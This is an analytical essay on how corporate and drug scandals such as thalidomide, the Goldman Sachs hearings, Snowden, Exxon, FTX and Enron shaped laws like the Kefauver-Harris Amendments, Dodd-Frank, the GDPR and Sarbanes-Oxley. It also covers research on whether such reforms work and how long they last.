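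Drug companies presented the bill as an attack on free enterprise and advertised against it in magazines such as *Reader's Digest*. The American Medical Association, whose journal depended on drug advertising, argued that only practising doctors could judge whether a drug worked. *The New England Journal of Medicine* supported most of the bill but asked why drug makers should face different patent rules from other industries. Wilkening adds that Kefauver refused to remove any provision, and that President Kennedy, who had won narrowly in 1960, was unwilling to risk losing political support over the bill.

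### A near miss becomes news

Thalidomide was a sedative developed by the German company Chemie Grünenthal. From 1957, pregnant women took it for nausea and insomnia. It damaged the fetus, and thousands of children were born with short or missing arms and legs. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes an early warning about a different harm, in which a doctor, Leslie Florence, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* that patients who took the drug for many months had developed tingling and coldness in their feet and hands.

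The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to clear it because the evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal, not because she knew it caused birth defects. She was using powers Congress had created after the Elixir deaths. The Cato Institute (2024), in an article critical of the later law, points out that nobody had linked the drug to birth defects when Merrell applied. The company withdrew its application once the danger became known.

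Carpenter and Sin describe the thalidomide birth defects as a slowly developing epidemic. For most Americans, the defects became an event in July 1962, when Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA "heroine", Frances Kelsey, had kept a bad drug off the market. Mintz got the story from Kefauver's subcommittee, whose bill was in trouble. According to Asterisk, Carpenter calls it "a carefully timed leak". Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August.

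Merrell had also sent thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors as an experimental drug, without the FDA's knowledge. This made it harder for opponents of reform to argue that the existing law had worked, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. Kennedy warned people at a press conference that they might have the drug at home. Lehnhard cites a 1962 survey that found 3,879 women of childbearing age who had received it, nine of whom had malformed babies. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) gives a total of 17 such births.

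Kingdon's policy window was now open, and Kefauver had a bill ready. The House approved the final version by 347 votes to none on October 4, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*, and Kennedy signed it six days later. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the law to the "national shock" over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. McFadyen thought Congress would probably have passed nothing without the tragedy. The timing supports both views, since a bill that had been failing for over a year passed unanimously within three months of the *Post* article.

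### What the law required

The table compares the main requirements of the 1962 law with the problems that thalidomide exposed.

| Requirement | Connection with thalidomide |
|---|---|
| Proof from well-controlled studies that a new drug works | Little: thalidomide did work as a sedative |
| FDA approval before sale | Close: under the old law, an application took effect automatically if the FDA missed its deadline |
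| Animal tests before human trials, including tests on pregnant animals | Close: the harm was to the fetus |
| Informed consent from people in trials, with some exceptions, and records of the trials | Close: American women received the drug while it was experimental |
| Prompt reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale | Close abroad, where thalidomide was on sale |
| Generic names and side effects in advertisements to doctors | Little: Kefauver had wanted clearer names and more honest advertising before the scandal |
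| Factory inspections at least every two years, and batch tests for all antibiotics used in people | None |

The law's rules on trials addressed the way thalidomide had reached American women. The FDA drafted some provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide disaster, and Kefauver added them to his bill. Even so, animal tests might have missed the danger, because rats are much less sensitive to the drug than people are. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted by Econlib, argue that the law "would have done little or nothing" to prevent the tragedy. They are right about proof of efficacy, the law's best-known requirement, but they overlook the rules on trials.

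The most important part of the 1938 law turned out to be the clause that Congress added because of the deaths, whereas the most important part of the 1962 law was the requirement for proof of efficacy, which officials and Kefauver had wanted for other reasons.

Kefauver had mainly wanted to lower prices, but Congress removed the compulsory licences, the limits on patents and most of the other measures meant to do so. Thalidomide gave supporters of these measures no new argument, because a cheaper version of the drug would have been just as dangerous. Time magazine predicted that the law would not lower any prices and might raise some by a few cents. It also expected that the leading companies, which already had high standards, would hardly notice the change, while weaker competitors would have to spend more. Large companies therefore had less reason to fight the final version than the original.

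The longer trials also delayed sales. In 1984 Congress compensated companies by extending patents on new drugs, which Wilkening notes was the opposite of Kefauver's goal. The same act made it easier to sell generic copies once a patent expired, which eventually brought some of the competition Kefauver had wanted.

### Slower laws in Germany and Britain

Thalidomide harmed thousands of children in West Germany and hundreds in Britain, but both countries took longer than the United States to pass a comprehensive drug law. Britain first set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of a painkiller, connects the committee and its "yellow card" system for reporting side effects directly to thalidomide. The committee had no legal power to stop sales and relied on companies' cooperation. In 1968, Parliament passed the Medicines Act, which required a licence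 for new medicines.

West Germany adopted its first general drug law in 1961, months before the public learned what thalidomide did. The law required companies to register their drugs but not to prove them safe or effective. Parliament tightened the rules in 1964 and passed a comprehensive law in 1976. By then, West German law also had to comply with European rules, the first of which were adopted in 1965, partly in response to thalidomide.

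The amount of harm clearly does not explain the order in which the three countries legislated. The United States had a detailed bill and a senator looking for a way to revive it. Britain's voluntary system probably made a statute less urgent, and German legislators had only just finished a drug law when the scandal broke. A comparison of three countries with different constitutions can't show how much the American bill mattered, but a worse disaster evidently did not make up for the lack of such a bill.

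British officials had also worried about the cost of drugs in the 1950s, but they avoided regulating it because they did not want to damage relations with a successful export industry. Thalidomide led to safety controls in Britain too, without requiring anyone to reopen the argument about prices.

### Peltzman's critique

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the 1962 law had done patients more good than harm. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he compared what consumers gained from buying fewer ineffective drugs with what they lost because effective ones never reached the American market.

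Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports his finding that the law and the way the FDA enforced it had halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion that did not work. He also found that weaker competition cost consumers an extra $50 million a year, and that the net cost, in illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, was $300 million to $400 million a year. Hooper and Henderson make a similar argument today, calling the law a second and larger thalidomide tragedy.

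McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) were among the economists who soon responded to Peltzman's paper, in a published comment titled *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Any such estimate is difficult because the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law took effect, and it fell in other countries too. In Britain, where companies faced lighter regulation in the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending also fell, but by less than in the United States. The American law therefore probably reduced innovation, though a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 would exaggerate the effect.

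A count of new drugs also leaves out what the law did to old ones. The FDA had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. About 4,000 of these were still on the market, according to the agency. The review took most of the pills that combined several antibiotics, or an antibiotic with a cold remedy, off the market. It was still going on in 1973, so Peltzman could not have measured its full benefit.

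His critique is strongest if doctors can find out for themselves which drugs work. In the 1950s, however, they learned about new drugs largely from advertising, and Wilkening reports that some advertisements ran at the same time as studies disproving their claims. According to a 1977 article in the Cato Institute's archive on whether drug regulation had become overprotective, some regulation did seem necessary because the market supplied poor information. The 1962 law made companies produce better evidence. Some had already begun to run randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, but the FDA's demands made them standard.

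Some of the delay came from the way the FDA applied the law. By the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached Europe before the United States. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund faster reviews. The reviewer in Asterisk, who used to work at the FDA, writes that the lag has gone and that the agency has recently been the fastest in the world. Companies must still prove that their drugs work, and the trials this requires remain expensive.

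## When scandal overcomes business lobbying

Drug companies stalled Senator Kefauver's bill until thalidomide became news. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee try to explain reversals like this in their 2026 book *Billionaire Backlash*. They argue that large companies usually get the regulation they want, and that corporate scandals are one of the few things that can make politicians side with the public instead, at least for a time.

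### Why organised firms usually win

Suppose a new rule would cost a bank $50 million a year and save each of its ten million customers $5. The total savings equal the bank's loss, but the bank will hire lobbyists to fight the rule, while almost no customers will write to a legislator to support it. This is a collective action problem: people who share an interest fail to pursue it because each would have to make the effort but would receive only a tiny part of the benefit. Lee told Simon in *In wake of public outrage, professor sees hope for democracy* that about 200 food-safety bills had died in Congress before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the American meat industry in 1906.

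Companies also benefit from voters' inattention. A politician who votes with them on a technical bill runs little risk, because few voters will hear of it. The risk comes from latent opinion, a widely held but weak public preference that politicians can ignore until something activates it. The political scientist V. O. Key wrote in 1961 that latent opinion was about the only kind that made governments anxious. Politicians can read the polls and they know the activists, but they can't tell which latent opinions will eventually lose them votes.

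In Culpepper and Lee's account, a scandal activates latent opinion by giving people simple information about wrongdoing and making them angry, all at the same time. People also learn that others have seen the news and are angry. Opposing reform openly then becomes politically risky, since a legislator who blocks the bill seems to be defending the culprit. Someone must still have a bill to offer, so the theory relies on Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. Culpepper told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that a scandal both reveals opinions and pulls scattered ones together, but that most of them exist beforehand.

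*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) counts corporate scandals as focusing events. To do so, it relaxes two of Birkland's conditions: that the harm falls on a definable group, and that policymakers and the public learn of it at the same time. For example, the paper considers the 2008 financial crisis a focusing event, although it notes that Goldman Sachs knew the market was collapsing well before the public did.

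### Hard and easy issues

Culpepper and Lee expect scandals to work mainly on "hard" issues, a term they take from a 1980 article by Edward Carmines and James Stimson. On a hard issue, people have no gut reaction, have to figure out where their interests lie, and know they lack a settled view. On an "easy" issue, they answer at once, often by following their party. Climate change is scientifically complicated, but it is an easy issue for most Americans because they made up their minds about it long ago.

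Bank regulation looks like a hard issue for the public. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed six rich countries and found that at least 40 per cent of respondents in each said they understood the main questions about finance only slightly well or not at all. Party loyalty gives people little guidance either. In *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Lee found no significant relationship between the party Australians supported and their views on financial regulation.

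### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

Millions of Americans lost their jobs or homes because of the financial crisis of 2008, but a year and a half later the main reform bill was still stuck in the Senate. To win concessions, Republicans were using the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate.

Senator Carl Levin's investigations subcommittee had meanwhile spent more than a year looking into the crisis. Bean (2021), who worked on the inquiry, recalls that it eventually covered over 50 million pages of documents and 150 interviews. On April 27, 2010, Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours. The bank had sold its clients packages of risky mortgage debt while betting that the housing market would fall. Goldman argued that experienced investors could judge such deals for themselves. But Levin's staff had found emails in which the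 bank's employees called one of the products a "shitty deal". When Levin asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt about that, Viniar replied that it was "very unfortunate to have on email".

Republicans blocked the bill that same day for the second time that week, according to Democracy Now!. They gave way within days, and the Dodd-Frank Act became law in July. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) quotes Culpepper and Lee as saying that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the substance, and that "what changed was the political cost to Republicans of opposing the bill." Culpepper and Lee's *The Art of the Shitty Deal* says the hearings also gave reporters a clear story, with Goldman and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, representing the finance industry.

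The hearing may deserve less credit than its timing suggests. Senators who filibuster to win concessions expect to settle eventually, and talks on a bipartisan deal were still going on that week. Bean claims only that the hearings "helped" to break the filibuster. They may have had more effect on the terms of the settlement. Culpepper says the bill became much tougher on banks that trade with their own money. Even then, small community banks kept the exemptions they had won at the start, and he thinks the bill could not have passed without those exemptions.

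### Snowden and European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, presented a draft in early 2012, and technology companies tried to weaken it. Culpepper told Grossmann on the podcast *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026) that Google had more lobbyists on the bill than the European Commission had staff. On June 2, 2013, Jan Philipp Albrecht, who was steering the bill through the European Parliament, complained of more than 3,000 amendments, 80 per cent of them from outside the EU.

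Four days later, newspapers published the first documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency. The documents described how the agency collected ordinary people's data, and they implicated large technology companies. Reding presented her regulation as Europe's answer. In March 2014 the Parliament passed it with only ten votes against. National governments agreed their position in June 2015, and the regulation took effect in May 2018.

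Like the 1962 drug law, the GDPR only loosely matches the scandal behind it, because it largely does not regulate intelligence agencies. Lee also partly credits the law to Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who campaigned against Facebook's use of personal data.

The same leaks produced no general privacy law in the United States. Supporters of one inside the Obama administration had no bill ready. By the time they did, the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, was trying to repair relations with the technology companies and insisted on consulting them. The proposal was so weak by the end that privacy advocates disowned it, while the companies wanted no law at all. Europe had an advantage partly because a bill was already in parliament. But the scandal also involved the American government's own agency, which had tapped the German chancellor's phone, so the comparison can't show how much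 the bill mattered.

### What the experiments measured

These cases do not show whether scandals change what voters want. The *Banklash* study tested this in 2020 with 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. About 17,500 returned for the first experiment, in which each person read one news article chosen at random. Some read about a real scandal at a bank in their own country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its customers. A control group read about an ordinary company, such as Office Depot. Everyone then responded to six statements, for example that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5.

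The scandal article came in five versions. One gave only the facts, two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, one blamed cosy relations between banks and government, and one followed a particular victim. Compared with the control article, they raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13 to 17 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The differences between versions were not statistically significant. Lee, a former political organiser, had expected the victim's story to work best, but it did about as well as the plain facts. Recent research on identifiable victims has also found weak effects.

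The effect was statistically significant in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or Britain. Later in 2020 the researchers repeated the test with different banks and the version about cosy relations. The overall effect fell to 0.06 points, and the effect was significant only in Australia, France and Britain. Culpepper and colleagues think the Swiss trust their banks too much for a scandal to activate much latent opinion, and their survey found higher trust there.

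The American result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the second article was about Goldman Sachs, the bank in the theory's leading case. Culpepper and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect partly to that autumn's presidential campaign. If they are right, a heated election can weaken a scandal's effect.

A shift of a tenth of a point is unlikely to influence a senator. Politicians may care more about how important an issue is to voters, which *In the Metaverse* also measured. In March 2023, 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read either a neutral business story or an article about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The scandal article raised the personal importance of technology regulation by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Support for regulation rose in all four countries,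 by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain, and the effect did not differ significantly between left and right. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36 per cent in the earlier survey to 50 per cent afterwards.

The article also reported that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which alone could have angered readers. Like the bank experiments, this one recorded people's answers soon after they had read a long article about one company. A real scandal competes with other news, though people may also hear about it many times.

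### Exxon and an issue already settled

From the late 1970s, Exxon scientists accurately forecast global warming. According to testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade and in 1982 warned executives of "potentially catastrophic" effects. In public, the company spent decades emphasising how uncertain climate science was. The news site Inside Climate News revealed this in 2015.

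Exxon had misled the public much as Goldman had misled its clients, but Culpepper and Lee find no visible effect of the revelations about Exxon on American climate policy. They did cause the company legal trouble. Politico reported that state attorneys general were preparing subpoenas and that support for legal action was spreading well beyond environmental activists.

Culpepper and Lee's explanation is that climate had become an easy issue. Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on it in the early 1990s, but by 2015 it divided them more than almost any other subject. In 2023 the two researchers surveyed 36,000 people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Americans were exceptionally certain that they understood climate change well enough to have an opinion, though their views on it were not unusual.

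In an experiment in the same four countries, people read about what Exxon had known. British, French and German readers then wanted more climate regulation and considered the issue more important to them personally. In the United States, Democrats wanted more regulation, but Republicans did not change their minds. Neither group came to see the issue as more important to them personally.

Culpepper also suggests that the difference arose because Americans had less latent anger towards oil companies than Europeans did. Only one of the four countries resisted the scandal, so it is hard to separate this explanation from the effect of certainty. The survey also measured certainty eight years after the revelations. A stronger test would classify issues as hard or easy before a scandal breaks, because anyone who already knows the outcome can explain a failure by calling the issue easy.

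### FTX and two versions of one scandal

Cryptocurrency should have been an issue on which a scandal could bring change. More than 70 per cent of Americans in Culpepper and Lee's research said they knew little about it, and their answers to test questions confirmed this. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used customers' money to fund bets by his own trading firm. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed he was guilty of fraud.

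Democrats and Republicans disagreed about why FTX had collapsed. In a survey soon afterwards, 31 per cent of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14 per cent of Republicans. The gap was wider among people who had heard the news from outlets on their own side, at 42 per cent to 12 per cent. Left-leaning outlets wrote about an unregulated "Wild West", while right-leaning ones concentrated on Bankman-Fried's character and his large donations to the Democratic Party. In Stone's terms, both sides told a story with a culprit, but only the left-leaning story implied that a new law was needed.

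People choose their news sources, so these figures can't show that the coverage caused the split, but an experiment the following spring suggests that it contributed. When Americans of both parties read the same article, which described the fraud and the unclear rules, support for regulating cryptocurrency rose by 0.23 points among Republicans but did not change among Democrats, who already strongly favoured regulation.

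Prosecutors convicted Bankman-Fried under existing law, which weakened the case for a new one. Congress passed a law in 2025 on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, but by then the industry was powerful again. Ferguson, Chen and colleagues describe how leading cryptocurrency companies and billionaires had backed Donald Trump early in the 2024 campaign and turned him from a sceptic into a champion. A hard issue is apparently not enough to bring reform if the culprit is closely tied to one party, an exception that Culpepper, Lee and Shandler accept.

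### Whether scandals can still do this

Prospect objects that Culpepper and Lee's most convincing successes are at least ten years old. Since then news audiences have become more fragmented, party loyalties have hardened and deliberate disinformation has spread. Scandals about politicians lost much of their force in the United States between Watergate and the Monica Lewinsky affair, and corporate scandals may be losing theirs too. The media scholar Karpf adds that billionaires now own many of the outlets that would have to report such scandals. The Ellison family controls CBS, Elon Musk bought Twitter and Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*.

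A more recent success came in California, where a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, was collecting signatures in 2018 for a public vote on data privacy when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. State legislators concluded that his measure would win, so they passed a privacy law themselves, which they could amend later. Technology companies immediately began to undermine the law. In 2020 Mactaggart put a stricter version to the voters, which the legislature could strengthen but not weaken, and about 56 per cent approved it. Both laws relied on a ballot procedure that doesn't exist at the federal level.

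Culpepper and Lee concede much of the objection. In their last chapter they write that billionaires "can now sow immediate doubt" about scandals that would once have restrained them. They propose that an independent regulator grade news sites for truthfulness, which Karpf considers far too weak. Culpepper also told Kempf that corporate scandals are among the few subjects that left-wing and right-wing media still cover similarly. The Facebook experiment partly supports him, since conservatives and progressives reacted alike as recently as 2023. But the researchers gave both groups the same article, and Prospect questions whether people will still get the same account when the next scandal breaks.

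Lee also conceded to Grossmann that a study pooling every corporate scandal would probably find little average effect on regulation. He said the book is meant to show what scandals can achieve in exceptional cases.

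## Enron and whether laws made after scandals work and last

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, admitted in the autumn of 2001 that it had overstated its profits. Many of its energy contracts had no market price, so managers could largely choose what value to report. It had also moved liabilities into separate entities that did not appear on its balance sheet. The company went bankrupt in December, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed as well.

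Congress responded to the Enron scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which changed how American companies report their finances and who checks them. Critics cite the Act as a leading example of bad law made in a hurry, and business groups are still trying to narrow it.

### From Enron to WorldCom

Congress nearly failed to pass a law after Enron's collapse. It held its first hearing in December 2001, and ten committees eventually held more than forty. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, recounts that the Republican House passed a fairly mild bill on April 24, 2002, by 334 votes to 90. The accounting profession supported the bill.

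Democrats controlled the Senate by a single vote and wanted stricter rules. Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the banking committee, took until the end of May to write a bill that all the committee's Democrats would accept, and Republicans proposed more than a hundred amendments. He won over Michael Enzi, the only certified accountant in the Senate, by allowing up to two accountants on a new oversight board. Even then, the majority leader hoped for a vote only after the August recess, and opponents thought the pressure for reform after Enron had faded.

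On June 26, news broke that the telephone company WorldCom had also falsified its accounts. The majority leader moved the vote up to July, and the bill's main opponent stopped trying to block it. The *Legal Times* later wrote that the accounting industry's lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". The Senate debated the bill for about a week under rules that restricted amendments. Both chambers approved the final version almost unanimously on July 25, and President Bush signed it five days later.

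Senator Jon Corzine, a member of the committee, said the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals that followed Enron. WorldCom does seem to have reinforced the effect of Enron, as Birkland would expect. But other pressures were growing in the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much difference WorldCom would have made in a calmer year. By July 23 the S&P 500 had fallen by more than a third in a year, and an election was due in November. The main networks' evening news carried 471 stories about corporate scandals between January and July 2002, compared with 52 in the same months of 2001.

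### What the Act requires

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The Act also bars these firms from selling certain other services, such as designing financial information systems, to the companies they audit. An auditor that earns consulting fees from a client may be reluctant to challenge the client's accounts.

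The Act requires a company's audit committee, the group of directors that deals with the auditor, to be independent of management. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and they can lose bonuses if the company later has to correct those accounts. Companies must disclose more about off-balance-sheet deals like Enron's, and they may not lend money to their executives. The Act also increased criminal penalties for fraud, protected whistleblowers and gave investors longer to sue.

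Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to report on the managers' assessment.

Some of these ideas were years old. Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, under President Clinton. In 2000 he tried to stop auditors from selling consulting services to their clients, but the accounting profession largely defeated him with support from both parties. Two years later, Senate Democrats relied on him and his former chief accountant for advice. He was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, with a proposal ready when the policy window opened.

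The ban on loans had much less preparation. On July 9, 2002, Bush urged company boards to stop lending to executives. Three days later the Senate added a ban to the bill without debate or a recorded vote. Sarbanes's committee had chosen to require only disclosure, because witnesses had said such loans were sometimes justified.

### The charge of "quack" governance

Romano, a law professor at Yale, called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "quack corporate governance". She concentrates on four requirements: independent audit committees, the limits on consulting, the loan ban and certification of the accounts. She accepts that successful reforms usually recycle older proposals, but objects that Congress ignored existing research suggesting these four would do little for investors.

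Romano's shorter article, *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), summarises several performance studies, none of which found a link between an audit committee's independence and how well the company did. Research on certification gave mixed results. Investors apparently learned nothing new from it in one study, but they welcomed early certification by bank holding companies in another. Romano suggests making certification optional.

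The debates support her account of how Congress worked. Twenty-one senators spoke about the limits on consulting, but only nine mentioned certification, eight mentioned audit committees and six mentioned loans. Most of them were just listing reasons to vote for the bill.

Her case that the rules were useless is weaker. She acknowledges that much of the research she reviews was not available to Congress in 2002. Company performance is an odd test for rules meant to prevent false accounts. Fraud on Enron's scale is rare, so a rule that stopped one such case could be worthwhile even if it made no visible difference to ordinary companies. The four requirements she examines do not include the oversight board or Section 404. Much of the Act could therefore be sound even if she is right about all four.

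Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the Act was unevenly drafted and that Congress passed it without the usual examination. He thinks the attacks on it were so fierce partly because it went against the academic theory that American corporate law was already evolving in a "race to the top". He believes the Act had improved governance, but says that conclusive data on its costs and benefits did not yet exist.

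Later research has not settled the matter. *SOX after Ten Years*, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan's 2014 review of more than 120 studies, found that the Act's direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, but declined over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, though there was only weak evidence that the Act was responsible. Claims that it discouraged risk-taking or kept companies off the stock market were also unproven, and Coates and Srinivasan could not say whether the benefits exceeded the costs. As with the 1962 drug law, researchers have too few comparable companies not covered by the Act to show what would have happened without it.

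### Why rules weaken after a crisis

Some critics conclude that Congress should avoid legislating after a crash. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, replies that a crisis is usually the only time investors can win against financial companies, because investors face the collective action problem that Culpepper and Lee describe. Spence and Prentice (2007) had already made this argument about corporate governance in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, a reply to Romano.

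In Coffee's account, a crisis encourages political entrepreneurs to organise investors, and a law passes. Attention then fades, as in Downs's cycle, and the companies regain their advantage. Regulators water down the detailed rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress trims the law. Coffee calls this pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He agrees that hurried laws contain mistakes, but says that the later phase usually removes them quickly. However, the lobbying that removes these mistakes can also remove rules that work.

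Most of Coffee's examples come from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act required regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage bankers to take dangerous risks. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, reports that regulators drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither. Dodd-Frank also imposed closer supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Coffee thinks the original threshold was probably too low, but he points out that Countrywide, the largest American subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds.

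Reforms passed after scandals erode at different speeds. American securities laws from the 1930s survived largely untouched for about half a century. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash had more vivid villains than the 2008 crisis, and that the reforms that followed addressed their conduct more directly. The European Union reformed finance more slowly than the United States after 2008 but had not reversed course by 2018. He attributes this to the EU's fragmented politics, in which no single party can win control and undo earlier reforms, so the fragmentation that delays a law can also protect it.

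One of Coffee's historical examples does not fit. He traces the cycle back to 1720, when he says the bursting of the South Sea Bubble led an angry Parliament to ban companies without a royal charter. But Parliament passed the ban, the Bubble Act, in June, before the bubble burst in September and October. Coffee mentions in a footnote that the South Sea Company supported the ban because it wanted less competition.

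He may also underestimate the defenders of reform. The study *After Dodd-Frank* argues that small advocacy groups influenced the reforms in ways that theories of business power do not explain.

### The shrinking reach of Section 404(b)

The requirement that auditors report on internal controls has followed Coffee's pattern most closely. In 2004 the oversight board interpreted Section 404(b) as requiring a full audit of the controls, which was more than the statute required. Companies protested, and Coffee agrees that the cost was too high for smaller ones. The board relaxed its standard within about three years. In 2012 Congress exempted newly listed businesses that temporarily qualify as "emerging growth companies".

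In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. Only the largest category of companies would still need the auditor's report (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). The threshold for that category would rise from $700 million to $2 billion in public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, hopes the proposal will persuade more companies to list on the stock market.

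According to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, the SEC estimates that 80.8 per cent of about 6,000 companies would be exempt. These companies, some of which are exempt already, account for only 6.5 per cent of the total public float. Most of investors' money would therefore stay in companies that need the report, including any established company of Enron's size. The law professor Georgiev (2026) nevertheless objected in a letter to the SEC that the plan would turn what Congress designed as a temporary concession into the permanent default.

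Organised business asked for the change. The National Association of Manufacturers says in *SEC Proposes Significant Relief for Small and Mid-Size Companies* that it requested this type of relief in April 2026, a month before the proposal. Accounting firms are on the other side. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that they are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. The accounting profession had fought Levitt's reforms, but it now had a financial reason to defend part of the law that followed them. A rule may last longer if an industry earns money from it than if it protects only scattered investors.

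Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a 2026 proposal by the oversight board to drop, among other things, its requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. The board adopted that requirement only in 2024, so removing it would be weak evidence of how long reactions to Enron last.

### Scandals and regulation in 26 countries

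In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (2017), Hail, Tahoun and Wang looked for a general pattern across 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They and local assistants searched newspaper archives and historical literature for corporate scandals, and legal records for new rules. They counted an event as an accounting scandal if it involved financial reporting, broke the moral or legal standards of the time, had serious consequences for outsiders such as shareholders, and caused a public outcry. They also included other corporate scandals, such as bribery and insider trading. They found 2,244 scandals, 888 of them strictly about accounting, and 1,081 regulations, 613 of them on accounting.

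The researchers then used a Granger causality test. It asks whether the past values of one series help to predict another, once the second series' own past has been taken into account. For each country and year, they recorded whether at least one scandal came to light and whether at least one new regulation passed. Their model for regulation was, in simplified form:

log odds of a new regulation = a + b × S + c × R + controls

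S is the share of the previous three years that had a scandal, and R is the share that had a new regulation. The controls are income per person, inflation and lasting differences between countries. The estimate of b is 0.43. A matching equation predicts scandals, and the estimated effect of past regulation in it is 0.66. The table shows what the estimates mean for a typical country.

| Change in the previous three years | Chance of a scandal this year | Chance of a new regulation this year |
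|---|---|---|
| From no scandals to one or more every year | 16% → 52% | 16% → 22% |
| From no new regulation to some every year | 21% → 35% | 15% → 31% |

Scandals predict regulation only modestly. Three years of scandals raise the chance of a new rule by 6 percentage points, compared with 16 points for three years of rule-making. Regulation also predicts a 14-point increase in the chance of later scandals. If new rules generally prevented misconduct and nothing else changed, that chance should fall.

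When Hail and colleagues tested each country separately, scandals significantly predicted regulation in 14 countries, including Britain, Germany and India. Regulation significantly predicted scandals in 15, including Spain, China and Australia. Neither result was significant in the United States. These tests used a lenient 10 per cent significance threshold and did not control for income or inflation. With those controls added, only three of the 14 results and four of the 15 remained significant. Short records in some countries make real effects harder to detect, but economic growth may also have increased both scandals and regulation.

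The combined results for all countries are firmer, though some are firmer than others. The link from scandals to regulation is only borderline significant when the model allows for worldwide trends. When the analysis is limited to accounting scandals and accounting rules, that link disappears once the model includes income and inflation. The link from regulation to later scandals holds in both checks, but is weaker for accounting.

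The pattern also changes over time. Before 1946, regulation predicted scandals but scandals did not significantly predict regulation, perhaps because fewer governments answered to voters and many laws came through war or colonial rule. Both links were significant from 1946 to 2015, but neither was in the years since 1970 alone. By then scandals were so common that a yes-or-no measure could hardly distinguish one year from another. Japan had only eight years without a scandal in that period, and Britain had six.

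### Why scandals might follow regulation

Companies may respond to a new rule by moving their misconduct to areas it does not cover. A rule can also turn accepted behaviour into a scandal. Some American companies treated bribes to foreign officials as a normal business expense until Congress outlawed them in 1977. The SEC brought eight cases under that law in its first ten years and more than 50 in its first twenty. On this explanation, a rise in scandals can mean the law is working.

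Weak enforcement is another possible explanation, but it more easily explains why scandals did not become less likely than why they became more likely. A growing stock market could also produce more companies, more fraud and more rules at the same time, and income per person measures that growth only roughly. Hail and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between the explanations they propose.

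Their method also ignores the size of a scandal, so Enron counts for no more than a much smaller fraud, and Britain's railway mania of 1845, which ruined many families, counts as a single event. A rule that made frauds smaller but no rarer would therefore seem to have failed. The three-year averages also exclude the current year, so WorldCom's exposure in June 2002 does not affect the model's prediction of a law that passed a month later.

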